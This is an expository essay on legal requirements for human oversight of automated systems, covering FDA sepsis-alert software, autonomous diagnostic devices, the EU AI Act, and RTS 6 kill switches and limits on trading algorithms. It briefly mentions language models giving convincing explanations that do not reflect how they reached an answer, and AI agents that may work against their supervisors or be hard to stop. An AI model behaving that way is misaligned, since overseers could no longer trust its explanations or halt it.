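### A sepsis alert that shows its reasons and one that does not

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which a delay of hours can matter. Two hypothetical programs read laboratory results, temperature and blood pressure from a hospital record and warn a nurse when a patient probably has sepsis. The first displays only "high risk". The second also lists the abnormal values, the published criteria they match, any missing tests, and how well the program performed in similar patients.

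Both programs probably meet the first criterion if staff take the measurements only occasionally. Hourly pulse and oxygen readings would count as a pattern, and both programs would then fail that criterion. Both meet the second criterion if they use accepted medical information. Both fail the third because they point to a specific diagnosis, though the FDA might overlook this if they met every other requirement.

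Both programs fail the fourth criterion. The first gives the nurse nothing to review, and the second fails because an alarm about a life-threatening condition leaves too little time for the review. The FDA lists an alarm for stroke or sepsis among its examples of devices and makes no exception for alarms that come with an explanation.

Explaining its output affects whether a program is regulated as a device only when the decision is not urgent. Suppose the hospital used the same two programs at discharge to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis over the next three months, so that a doctor could plan follow-up visits. The program that shows its reasons could then fall outside device regulation, much like the FDA's example of a tool that estimates the risk of death in the first 90 days and first year after a lung transplant. The program that displays only "high risk" would still be a device.

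US law accepts a clinician's review in place of regulating the software only when the clinician has both the information and the time to do the review. If either is missing, the law still allows the software, but the manufacturer has to comply with medical device law. This test uses human oversight more carefully than "competent human intervention" does, and lawmakers could apply it well beyond medicine. For example, a bank employee who has two minutes to review each loan refusal would be unlikely to count as an independent reviewer.

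A weakness of the test is that software can meet it by being intended to let clinicians review the basis of a recommendation, even if they never do so. The FDA notes that developers may need to test with users whether their design allows independent review, but at the briefing, FDA officials had no specific tests to recommend. They also said that software built on a large language model may qualify if it sufficiently enables review. It could be hard to show that it does, since such a model can produce a convincing explanation that does not reflect how it reached its answer.

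Enforcement has also been slow. The FDA first authorised an AI diagnostic tool for sepsis, Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, in April 2024. By then, many American hospitals had been using sepsis alerts built into their record systems for years.

### What the clinician must do

The starting point in professional law is that using software does not reduce a clinician's duties. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the American licensing bodies, advised in 2024 that doctors who use AI remain responsible for their decisions. They should be able to explain why they followed a recommendation, and should record why they departed from one. The American Medical Association calls for defined points at which a doctor intervenes, and for doctors to apply their judgement earlier where the potential harm is greater. These statements are not statutes, but boards and courts can refer to them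 when deciding what a careful doctor would have done.

Several US states have written human review of AI output into law. In Texas, Senate Bill 1188 of 2025 lets practitioners use AI for diagnosis if they act within their licence, tell the patient and review the records the AI creates. An Illinois law of the same year bars AI from making independent therapeutic decisions in psychotherapy and requires a licensed professional to review and approve any treatment plan that AI drafts. California's Assembly Bill 3030 requires clinics to include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a person in any message about a patient's health written by generative AI, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed it.

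Other laws concern insurers, which use software to decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, reserves these decisions for a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved. The software may not itself deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A law Arizona passed in 2025 requires an insurer's medical director to review such denials personally, exercise independent medical judgement, and not rely solely on anybody else's recommendation.

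Arizona's wording is the stronger of the two because it addresses how the reviewer decides, and not only who signs. Even so, an inspector would find it hard to prove that a director had not exercised independent judgement. A 2023 ProPublica investigation by Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported that over two months in 2022, doctors at the insurer Cigna rejected more than 300,000 payment requests that a computer system had flagged, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A licensed doctor had formally signed off on every rejection. Cigna disputed the account and said the system sped up payment for routine procedures. Inspectors could check a minimum time per case or a maximum caseload much more easily than independent judgement, but none of these state laws sets either.

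### Devices that work without a clinician's reading

A regulator can allow diagnostic software to work without a clinician's review if it demands enough evidence about the software. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image. It screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Staff in an ordinary doctor's office photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another screening in twelve months. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no result.

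The FDA relied on a study of 900 patients with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The software correctly identified 87.4 per cent of those with more than mild disease and 89.5 per cent of those without it. The agency placed the device in its middle risk class, subject to special requirements that include clinical performance data and operator training. It also excluded patients who already have symptoms such as persistent loss of vision, or who have had laser treatment or surgery on the eye. Two similar systems followed, EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022.

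IDx-DR is autonomous for only one narrow task and does not treat patients. An eye specialist examines the patients it refers, so false alarms are usually caught. A missed case is more serious because the patient goes home and may not have another retinal exam for a year. The restrictions on its use reduce this danger by sending people with symptoms directly to a doctor.

Europe has also certified autonomous software. In 2022, ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received class IIb certification. It reports chest X-rays on its own when it classifies them as normal with high confidence, and leaves the rest to radiologists. Such software must identify the cases it should not decide, which resembles the FAA's requirement that an autonomous system handle every condition in which nobody can intervene.

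### Prescriptions without a doctor

Prescribing goes further than screening because the software's decision leads directly to treatment. In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The state ran the pilot under a programme that can relax state rules for AI experiments. The system covers about 190 common drugs and excludes controlled substances, such as opioids. It only renews existing prescriptions, so a clinician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug.

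Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the system could issue more in that class on its own. A review of 250 cases can easily miss rare errors. If a dangerous mistake occurred once in a thousand renewals, there would be about a 78 per cent chance that none would appear in the first 250. The pilot therefore also depends on later checks by the company and the state.

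A state can waive its own licensing rules, but not federal device law. The FDA regards software that gives recommendations to patients as a device, so Utah's agreement alone cannot settle whether such a system needs federal authorisation. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in January 2025, would let AI count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs, but only if the state allowed it and the FDA had authorised the system.

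### How the EU AI Act applies to medical devices

The AI Act adds its own oversight duties to European device law. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs third-party assessment. Rule 11 therefore largely determines which medical software Article 14 will cover. Most diagnostic AI falls in class IIa or above and is high-risk. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* predicts that only some self-certified class I devices will fall outside the high-risk category.

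MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) records that the association wanted the Digital Omnibus to apply the requirements for high-risk AI to manufacturers through device law alone. Machinery obtained such an arrangement by moving to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, where the Act's requirements apply only once the Commission has written them into the sector's own rules. Medical devices remain in Section A, so they must comply with both the Act and device law. The Commission might find it hard to use its power to limit Article 14 for medical devices, because device law requires manufacturers to reduce errors in use but has no general provision on human oversight.

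The August 2028 start date will also affect fewer products than it seems to, because the exemption for existing systems in the European Union's final text covers a whole type and model. If a manufacturer lawfully sells one copy of a diagnostic program in July 2028, it can keep selling new copies of the same design after the deadline without meeting the high-risk requirements. This gives manufacturers some reason to leave an old design unchanged, even where a better display would help clinicians notice errors.

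Medical devices may follow machinery into Section B. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published in December 2025 to simplify device law, would make this change. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report from June, notes that several governments support a single framework for medical AI, while some want to add to the Commission's proposed powers to set requirements for it. The European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027. If the change becomes law before August 2028, Article 14 may never bind medical device makers directly, and the Commission would have to decide how much of it to write into device law.

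## What European law requires of firms that trade by algorithm

European financial law controls trading algorithms mainly through the firms that use them. Regulators certify airliners, and notified bodies assess most diagnostic software, but no authority approves a trading algorithm before a firm switches it on. The firm needs authorisation to do business, and it must test its algorithms, decide when they are ready, set limits on them and monitor them.

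Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's directive on financial markets, sets out the basic duty. A&O Shearman's *ESMA announces intention to publish guidance on algorithmic pre-trade controls* (2025) explains that firms need effective systems and risk controls to ensure their trading systems are resilient and have enough capacity. Firms must also prevent erroneous orders and avoid contributing to a disorderly market. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, contains the detailed rules and has applied since January 2018.

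The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's financial markets regulator, helps national authorities supervise these rules consistently. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026) indicates what supervisors are likely to expect, though it is not binding. It relies on articles of RTS 6 that have applied since 2018.

### The path of an order

Suppose a pension fund asks an investment firm to buy 20,000 shares. The firm's execution algorithm might split the purchase into forty orders of 500 shares and choose a time and price for each. Each order passes through the firm's automatic checks and goes to a trading venue, such as a stock exchange. The venue adds it to the order book, a list of open offers to buy and sell, and matches it with an offer to sell.

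A firm can cancel an order until the venue matches it. After that, the firm has traded, and usually the only way to get rid of unwanted shares is to sell them, possibly at a loss. RTS 6 therefore imposes duties for both stages.

| Stage | Main duties | Articles of RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the algorithm goes live | Testing, authorisation and preset limits | 5–8 |
| Before an order reaches the venue | Automatic limits on price, value, volume and messages | 15 |
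| While the algorithm is trading | Monitoring by two functions, alerts and kill functionality | 12 and 16 |
| After a trade | Checks on records and on the firm's exposure to losses | 17 |

Software applies the limits in Article 15 to each order, while people set them in advance and deal with the alerts.

### Why a trader's approval does not change the rules

Some firms require a trader to approve orders before they go to the venue. ESMA still considers this algorithmic trading if an algorithm determined even one parameter of an order. It rejects the argument that the trader's approval exempts the firm from the rules because MiFID II defines algorithmic trading partly by "limited or no human intervention".

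Trading falls outside the rules only if a person determines all the parameters of an order. Using a program to alert a trader to an opportunity does not count as algorithmic trading, as long as no algorithm then executes the order. Software that only chooses which venue receives an order is an exception, but a "smart" router that also determines other parameters is not exempt.

In American medical law, a clinician's independent review can help to exempt a program from device regulation. Under ESMA's reading of the directive, a trader's approval does not help to exempt a firm from the rules on algorithmic trading, however careful the trader is. Supervisors therefore do not have to determine whether the approval was genuine, and firms cannot escape regulation by adding a person who clicks "yes". But this reading gives the directive's words about human intervention little effect, and a court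 could interpret them differently.

RTS 6 exempts an algorithm from most testing duties if it only decides what to buy or sell and a person executes the resulting orders without automation.

### Before an algorithm goes live

A firm must test an algorithm in an environment separate from its live systems. The tests must show that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways, that it keeps working under market stress, and that the firm can switch it off. A person designated by senior management must authorise the algorithm's deployment and any substantial update. For each material change to the software, the firm must record what changed and when, who made the change and who approved it.

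Before deploying an algorithm, the firm must also limit the number of financial instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it builds up, and the number of venues it uses. For example, a new algorithm might begin with small orders in ten shares on one exchange. The European Commission wants cautious limits and closer monitoring at this stage even if the algorithm has already worked well at another venue, because that success is only limited evidence of how it will perform in a new market.

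Each year the firm must assess its own compliance and stress-test its systems. One test uses twice the highest number of messages the firm handled in the previous six months. Risk management staff write the report on this assessment, and senior management approves it.

It is harder to tell when software that learns needs a new test. ESMA considers it good practice for firms to consider retesting after they retrain or modify a machine learning component. It also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. A firm that adjusts its model every night would need to compare the current version with the last one it tested, not only with the previous night's.

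### Staff who can challenge the traders

Under Article 3 of RTS 6, a firm must employ enough people who understand its algorithms, trading strategies, monitoring and legal obligations. It must keep their skills up to date through training and evaluate them regularly. Risk and compliance staff need enough knowledge to follow up automatic alerts and "sufficient authority to challenge" the staff responsible for the algorithms when trading becomes disorderly or raises suspicion of market abuse.

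This rule is more specific than the EU AI Act's requirement that overseers have "authority", because it identifies whom they must be able to challenge and in what circumstances. Much still depends on the firm, since a junior risk officer with the power to question a profitable trader may be reluctant to use it.

Article 2 requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work and to stay in continuous contact with colleagues who know the technical details. They must also have direct access to the kill functionality or be able to contact someone who has it at all times.

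### Limits that block an order

Article 15 requires four automatic limits on orders for every financial instrument:

- Price collars block or cancel orders outside a set price range, both for single orders and over a period of time.
- Maximum order values stop orders worth an unusually large amount of money.
- Maximum order volumes stop orders for an unusually large number of shares or other units.
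- Message limits stop the firm from submitting, changing or cancelling orders excessively often.

A size limit that covers only single orders can fail to stop an oversized order once it is split into smaller ones. In the pension fund example, if a trader types 2,000,000 shares instead of 20,000, the algorithm creates 4,000 orders of 500 shares, and each one passes a limit of 10,000 shares. ESMA therefore expects firms to check the original order as well as the smaller ones.

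An algorithm that is stuck in a loop and keeps buying after it has reached 20,000 shares would pass these two checks, because the original order and each small order would be within the limits. ESMA also wants firms to add up the small orders the algorithm has sent and compare the total with the original order.

Article 15(3) also limits repetition. After a strategy has run a set number of times, the system must disable itself until a designated member of staff turns it back on. If staff are distracted, the firm loses some trading time, but a faulty strategy does not keep running until someone intervenes, as it would with only a stop button. Article 14 of the AI Act has no such requirement.

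RTS 6 sets no figures for these limits, because a sensible maximum for a heavily traded government bond could be absurd for a small company's shares. A firm can therefore formally comply with limits so high that they block almost no orders. ESMA expects firms to justify their figures with data, to involve trading, risk and compliance staff in setting them, and to count how often the limits block an order. If a limit never blocks an order, it may be too high, or the algorithm may be working well.

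ESMA and national regulators reviewed these controls in 2024, after a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets that began with a trader's error at Citigroup. They found that most firms had built the controls into their trading, but practices often differed and were not always robust.

### Hard blocks and soft blocks

Firms must have hard blocks, which traders cannot override, for the limits in Article 15. Soft blocks, which are warnings that traders can override, are optional, though ESMA strongly recommends them.

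According to ESMA, a block that a trader or the trading desk can override is not a hard block. The trader must not be able to change the limit or get round it by splitting the order. A colleague's consent is not enough to change the limit. The firm must first review it thoroughly, and risk and compliance staff must take part in any change.

Soft blocks should have lower thresholds, so that they warn the trader before an order reaches the hard limit. ESMA recommends that overriding one take some effort, such as retyping the order's details, because people easily dismiss a warning that needs only one click. If a trader triggers several soft blocks, the staff who monitor trading should receive an alert.

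Article 15(6) allows a firm to send an order that its controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the decision, and a designated individual must authorise it. A trader therefore cannot override a block alone, whereas an airline captain can break a rule in an emergency and explain afterwards. This difference seems reasonable, since waiting for approval usually costs a trading firm money but could lead to the loss of an aircraft.

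### Two monitors and a five-second alert

Article 16 requires a firm to monitor all its algorithmic trading in real time for signs of disorder while it is sending orders. The trader in charge of the algorithm, who knows best what it is supposed to do, must do this. So must the risk management function or another independent risk control function, which has less reason to keep a profitable algorithm running.

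The second monitor must not report to the trader and must be able to challenge the trader's decisions. An outside company may do the monitoring. ESMA does not accept the head of a trading desk as independent of the desk's traders. It does not accept an IT department either, which it does not consider to have the powers and procedures to challenge a trader.

An airliner also has two people watching the automation, but one is the captain, who has final authority. RTS 6 gives no individual in a trading firm a comparable position. The European Commission wanted firms to depend less on "a single person or unit", partly so that nobody could conceal unauthorised trading. Sharing power could slow decisions, so the regulation also requires clear lines of accountability and regular tests of whether staff with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency. Regulators and trading venues must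 be able to contact the monitoring staff at all times.

The monitoring system must produce an alert within five seconds of the relevant event. The human response has no fixed deadline but must come "as soon as possible". An algorithm that sends 200 orders a second could send another 1,000 before the alert appears, and thousands more while an employee works out what is wrong. Human monitoring can limit the damage from a fault that lasts for minutes, but only the automatic limits can act on a fault that does its damage in the first second.

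After trading, both functions must continue to monitor the firm's exposure. The firm must be able to calculate this exposure in real time and compare its own records with those of venues, brokers and others. The comparison matters because a faulty system may also keep faulty records.

### Kill functionality without a single button

Under Article 12, a firm's kill functionality must reach every venue the firm is connected to and cover its clients' orders as well as its own. ESMA explained in *Kill functionality* (2017) that firms can use a combination of procedures and switches suited to their systems, and do not have to connect all those systems through one piece of software. However, "a single decision" must be able to lead to the immediate withdrawal of all orders or any subset of them.

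EconoTimes' *ESMA Revises EU Market Guidance as It Removes Obsolete Q&As* (2026) reports that ESMA removed some outdated answers on market rules in October 2026. But Article 12 can be interpreted without ESMA's answer, because it requires an ability to cancel orders and does not mention a button. Better Regulation's *Article 12 Kill functionality* lists no changes to the article since it began to apply.

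For each order it has sent, a firm must be able to identify the algorithm responsible and the trader, trading desk or client behind it. If one of thirty algorithms goes wrong, the firm can then cancel that algorithm's orders and leave the rest in place. Without this information, it would have to cancel all its orders or search through them while the faulty algorithm continued to trade.

Cancelling orders with the kill functionality does not reverse completed trades or, by itself, stop an algorithm from sending new orders. Article 14 of RTS 6 therefore requires separate arrangements for shutting down the algorithm or trading system and for managing the remaining orders and positions. A firm must have a policy on when to use the kill functionality, train staff in its emergency arrangements, and test those arrangements every year.

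A shutdown must also not create disorderly trading conditions. If a firm that continuously offers to buy and sell hundreds of different shares suddenly withdraws all its offers, other investors may find few people to trade with, and prices may jump. The firm may also have bought shares that it planned to offset with a sale elsewhere, and cancelling that sale would leave it exposed to a fall in their price. ESMA suggests "adequate and gradual procedures" to limit such disorder, even where a firm can shut down a unified system with one button. Acting gradually can conflict with cancelling immediately, so the firm has to work out in advance which situations call for which.

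### What the trading venue must do

The trading venue provides a second set of controls, which can still work when a firm has lost control of its own system. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), known as RTS 7, sets out the venue's duties. Its Article 18 also appears in the UK's rules, as the Financial Conduct Authority's *Article 18 Prevention of disorderly trading conditions*. Venues must limit how many orders each member can send per second, operate their own pre-trade controls, and have mechanisms to manage volatility, such as circuit breakers that pause trading when prices move too far.

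The venue must be able to suspend the access of a member or an individual trader, on its own initiative or at the request of others, including the regulator. It must also have its own kill functionality, which it can use in three situations:

- A member asks for help because it is technically unable to delete its orders.
- The order book contains erroneous duplicate orders.
- The venue's operator or the regulator has suspended access.

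A venue must also be able to cancel completed trades if its volatility mechanisms or trading system malfunction. Firms have no such power under RTS 6. Venues must publish their policies on these matters but may keep the exact thresholds secret, presumably so that traders cannot plan around them.

ESMA does not want firms to rely only on the venue's controls. A venue sees the orders that reach it, but may not know that a firm is making the same mistake on other exchanges. In April 2025, ESMA proposed rewriting the venue rules to add new requirements for circuit breakers, but the existing regulation was still in force in September 2026.

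### Algorithms from suppliers and orders from clients

Many firms buy or rent their trading software. Under Article 4 of RTS 6, these firms remain fully responsible for their obligations and must have enough knowledge and documentation to meet them. The AI Act instead divides its oversight duties between provider and deployer. Financial law makes it easier to identify who must answer to the regulator, but a firm may know much less about the software than its supplier does.

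ESMA tries to reduce this difference through the firm's contract with its supplier. The firm should have access to data, test documents and records, and an "unconditional capacity" to monitor, suspend or terminate the outsourced trading without the supplier's consent or help. If a firm cannot meet a technical requirement itself, the supplier may commit by contract to meeting it, but the firm remains responsible to the regulator. ESMA also expects the firm to help set the limits on outsourced trading, because the supplier cannot decide how much risk the firm should take.

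Some firms offer direct electronic access, which lets clients send orders to a venue under the firm's own trading code. The firm must apply its own limits and monitoring to each client's orders, separately from any controls the client has, and only the firm may change these limits. It must also be able to stop a client's orders and withdraw access. Before accepting a client, the firm must examine the client's systems, controls and trading history, and it must reassess the controls every year. If a client's algorithm goes wrong and the client does not notice, the firm may still be able to stop the orders.

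### The American market access rule

The closest US counterpart is Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which governs brokers and dealers with direct access to a market. The SEC proposed the rule before the Flash Crash and adopted it in November 2010, six months after the crash. Firms must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that appear erroneous because of their price or size or because they duplicate other orders. With limited exceptions, the firm must have direct and exclusive control of these checks. Its chief executive must certify every year that the checks comply with the rule.

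Unlike RTS 6, the American rule covers orders that people place by hand as well as those from algorithms. It is less specific about how people must supervise a running algorithm and does not expressly require kill functionality, two monitoring functions or an alert within five seconds. Annual certification gives one senior person a strong reason to care about the controls but cannot ensure that they work. The SEC found that Knight Capital had violated the rule in the 2012 trading failure that cost the firm more than $460 million.

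### Trading algorithms and the AI Act

Some trading algorithms meet the AI Act's definition of an AI system, but the Act does not class them as high-risk. ESMA gives no detailed reason for this, noting in its briefing only that AI-based algorithmic trading is currently outside the high-risk uses and that the list of these uses is subject to annual review. Trading is probably left out because the list focuses on uses that can harm particular people's health, safety or rights, such as recruitment and credit scoring, while a faulty trading algorithm mainly endangers firms and markets.

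The human oversight duties in Article 14 of the AI Act therefore do not apply to these algorithms, although transparency duties may apply if a system interacts directly with people. RTS 6 applies whether or not an algorithm uses AI. Neither RTS 6 nor MiFID II specifically addresses AI, but ESMA wants supervisors to check how firms consider AI in their annual assessments. Some firms already use neural networks or generative AI to produce trading signals, which conventional algorithms then turn into orders, often without human intervention. ESMA expects firms to account for the risks of these signals when setting their limits.

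ESMA also concludes that a firm should be able to explain how AI affects its algorithms' decisions. It derives this from the rule that compliance staff must have a general understanding of the algorithms, which is a rather weak basis for a demanding requirement. A firm might know how it trained a neural network and how the network performed in tests, yet be unable to explain why it recommended a particular trade. The limits in Article 15 do not depend on such an explanation, because a price collar blocks any order priced outside a set range, regardless of how the algorithm chose the price.

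## Four views of what AI law should take from these fields

Captains, doctors and trading firms all have legal duties of control, but these duties differ enough that people draw opposite lessons from them. Pilots' unions and medical associations conclude that a qualified person should still make the final decision. Critics of automation point to operators who took the blame for badly designed machines. Several legal scholars think lawmakers should copy the safeguards around the operator, such as design rules, training, preset limits and authorities with the power to intervene. Others doubt that much carries over to AI, because an AI agent can do far more kinds of things than an autopilot and may work against the people who supervise it. Few writers hold only one of these views.

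### A qualified person keeps the last word

The Air Line Pilots Association, the main pilots' union in the United States and Canada, describes two trained and rested pilots on the flight deck as an airliner's most important safety feature. It argues that crews have to deal with situations that the designers of automated systems did not foresee. In November 2010 an engine of a Qantas A380 burst shortly after take-off from Singapore, and the debris damaged wiring, fuel tanks and hydraulic systems. The aircraft's computers displayed so many fault messages that the crew needed about fifty minutes to work through the procedures. They skipped some of the fuel transfers that the procedures called for because they doubted that the fuel system was intact. Nobody on board was hurt.

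Failures on that scale are rare, but crews often handle smaller ones. A working group of the FAA and the airline industry reported in 2013 that pilots deal with a malfunction on about a fifth of normal flights. Holbrook and colleagues at NASA (2019) combined this figure with accident statistics and estimated that pilots manage a malfunction more than 150,000 times for every accident to which pilot error contributes. The ratio probably overstates how many accidents pilots prevent, since most malfunctions are minor and nobody knows how many would have ended in a crash without a pilot. But it does correct a bias in the usual statistics, because investigators count the accidents that pilots cause and have no similar count of the ones they prevent.

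The American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", to stress that software should enhance a doctor's thinking and not replace it. Crootof and colleagues relate this to a broader argument by the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, who wants AI to complement professionals in every field. His reasons include catching errors, but he also thinks meaningful work matters to people's self-worth and to the way communities govern themselves.

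Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight. He opposes oversight requirements but explains why they appeal to lawmakers. Judges, social workers and benefits officers have to treat everyone equally, which calls for fixed rules, and also respond to individual circumstances, which calls for discretion. An algorithm applies the same rule every time and cannot react to a circumstance that its designers left out. Lawmakers hope that adding a person who can override the result will provide both consistency and individual judgement.

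In 2019 the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI listed "human agency and oversight" first among its seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The Commission's proposal for the AI Act described human oversight, along with other safeguards, as "strictly necessary" to reduce risks to safety and fundamental rights. Canada's directive on automated decisions goes further by requiring a person to make the final decision wherever a federal agency's decision is likely to have a high impact.

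In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) defend a more demanding version of the idea. They argue that oversight never arises incidentally. An organisation has to assign people to it, train them and give them enough time, and should judge the result by whether harm becomes less likely or less severe. They also divide the work, so that a radiologist might correct one patient's report, a developer might monitor the system's performance over months and retrain it, and a compliance officer might enforce the legal requirements. They warn that a badly designed arrangement makes people responsible for preventing harm without enabling them to do so.

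The best objection is that a captain's final authority comes with licensing and regular training, while a law that only requires "a human" grants authority without ensuring competence. Professional bodies also have jobs to protect, and Crootof and colleagues point out that saving doctors' jobs is no gain if those doctors injure more patients.

### Rules that protect the machine and expose the operator

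Green thinks lawmakers rarely get the combination they hope for. Twenty of his 41 documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does. An agency can avoid such a rule by having somebody approve each result. With the most disputed government algorithms, in criminal justice and child welfare, a person usually makes the final decision anyway, so the restriction does not apply.

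Another fourteen documents stress that officials keep their discretion. Green objects that officials tend to reject an algorithm's good advice and accept its bad advice. The remaining seven require "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. They suggest that the person must be free to disagree with the algorithm, must understand how it works, and must weigh all the other relevant information. Green reads the research as showing that freedom to disagree and explanations of the algorithm do little to improve decisions, and that people find it very hard not to rely on the algorithm.

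His strongest example is *State v. Loomis*, which concerned COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS when sentencing, provided they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use the score if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that if it is allowed to, the court's own worries about errors and bias remain.

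Green also argues that these clauses make a doubtful system look safe and shift blame to the staff who use it. After a faulty facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the companies behind the software and the chief of police all blamed the investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. He and the vendors had chosen to use it, and the detectives could not have changed that decision. Green adds that if a system's purpose is unjust, even perfect checking would not help and would make the system harder to oppose.

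Green would therefore have agencies justify an algorithm in writing before they adopt it. They would have to show by experiment, first with lay people and then with the officials concerned, that people can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the proposal. Green thus puts the burden of proof on anyone who relies on a person to make a system safe, whereas EASA's study of reduced crews put it on those who wanted to remove a person.

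Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this transfer of blame after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators, whose instruments did not show the water level directly, believed there was too much water and shut off the pumps supplying more. Managers had also kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with the pipe where the accident began. Early headlines nevertheless blamed "human error".

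Elish sees the same pattern in the loss of Air France flight 447. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew stalled the aircraft and never recovered. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but American news reports put the pilots' mistakes first.

Operators do not always take the blame. When the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the mid-1980s, the press reported a computer fault. The accidents became public only after months of inquiry, when investigators had already blamed the manufacturer. Elish infers that moral crumple zones are most likely to form immediately after a highly publicised accident.

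Elish and Hwang (2015), in *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, trace the pattern through the history of the autopilot. In 1947 an American military aircraft crossed the Atlantic entirely under automatic control while most of the crew played cards or read. Courts still mostly held pilots and airlines responsible for accidents, rather than the makers of such equipment. In *Klein v. United States*, a small aircraft crashed in the turbulence behind a jet, and the court blamed the pilot for not using the autopilot. In another case, the plaintiff argued that the crew had accidentally switched off the autopilot before their aircraft hit a mountain, but the manufacturer escaped liability because the manual warned about the switch. Elish and Hwang call the operator a "liability sponge".

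Certification can have a similar effect. FAA guidance for small aircraft allowed three seconds between a pilot recognising an autopilot malfunction and starting to correct it in climb, cruise or descent, and one second during manoeuvres and approach. Elish and Hwang knew of no study that supported these figures. Elish argues that an autopilot that leaves the pilot the specified time is working as certified, so if the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed.

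*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) makes a related criticism of British and EU law. It finds that arrangements with a person in the loop often fail for reasons outside that person's control, and proposes that the law assign responsibility according to how each arrangement works, to avoid "scapegoating".

However, a rule that keeps pilots in command can lead to unfair blame after one crash and still have helped pilots prevent others. As Elish acknowledges, flying became much safer as automation spread, and pilots remained in command.

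### Limits, organisations and public powers

Crootof and colleagues share much of this criticism but do not conclude that lawmakers should abandon human involvement. They want the law to regulate the person and the machine as one system, starting with a statement of the person's role. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who justifies a decision to the public needs insight into the machine but no power over it. Someone who is there only to take the blame needs no power at all. If the law requires an alert driver in an automated truck, for example, everyone should know whether the driver is there to prevent crashes, to preserve a job or to bear legal liability.

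American railway law shows how detailed such regulation can become. Designers of systems that stop trains automatically must keep the operator actively involved and give timely feedback on what the system did and why. Warnings may use no more than seven colours, and urgent information belongs in the centre of the operator's view. Companies must also record their assumptions about human performance so that they can later compare them with experience. The same duty would have been useful for aviation's three-second rule.

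Nuclear regulators learned from the Three Mile Island accident and now require control rooms to reflect current research on how people work with machines. Their design guidelines run to 563 pages. The FDA gives medical device makers more general advice, presumably because patients' homes and hospital wards vary more than locomotive cabs.

Good design can still fail if the organisation punishes people for using their judgement. Many American states require doctors to consult a database before they prescribe opioids, and an algorithm called NarxCare scores the patient's risk. Its maker insists that doctors make the decision. But doctors who overrule a high score risk prosecution for overprescribing, so few are likely to correct the algorithm even when it flags a cancer patient by mistake.

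Teaching people to distrust the machine is not a general solution either. The captain of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* distrusted its navigation system, which kept malfunctioning, and often ran it in a backup manual mode. That mode turned off safeguards that could have prevented the ship's 2017 collision.

Crootof and colleagues used the 2021 draft of the EU AI Act as an example of what to avoid. The draft split duties between the provider and the user so that nobody was responsible for the whole, and it did not require users to train their overseers or give them authority. Article 26 of the final Act added those requirements, but responsibility is still largely split. It also remains difficult to check whether an overseer has protected fundamental rights, because they are hard to measure.

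Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, focuses on how law should organise the power to halt a running system. He argues that a stop button is only one part of an institution with four elements. The rules for algorithmic trading illustrate all four.

| Element | What the law has to settle | In European trading rules |
|---|---|---|
| Technical affordances | What can people stop, where, how fast and with what side effects? | Firms and venues can cancel unexecuted orders |
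| Interruption authority | Who may stop it, and against whose objection? | The firm's staff, the venue, and the regulator through the venue |
| Epistemic triggers | What evidence is enough to justify a stop? | Breached limits, alerts and signs of disorderly trading |
| Epistemic standing | Whose knowledge counts in the decision? | The trader's and that of an independent risk function |

A stop button achieves little by itself, as a case from February 2026 shows. A man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. Anyone could have pressed the marked stop button beside them, but nobody did until a transit employee arrived, and the man died ten days later.

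An escalator is also the easiest case, because the danger is visible and stopping is usually safe. In a chemical plant, an abrupt stop can cause the release it is meant to prevent, so trained operators have to shut the plant down in sequence. On a railway, halting one train affects the others. Perez treats AI agents as the hardest case, because they spread their activity over models, tools, cloud services and users, and stopping one part may leave the rest running.

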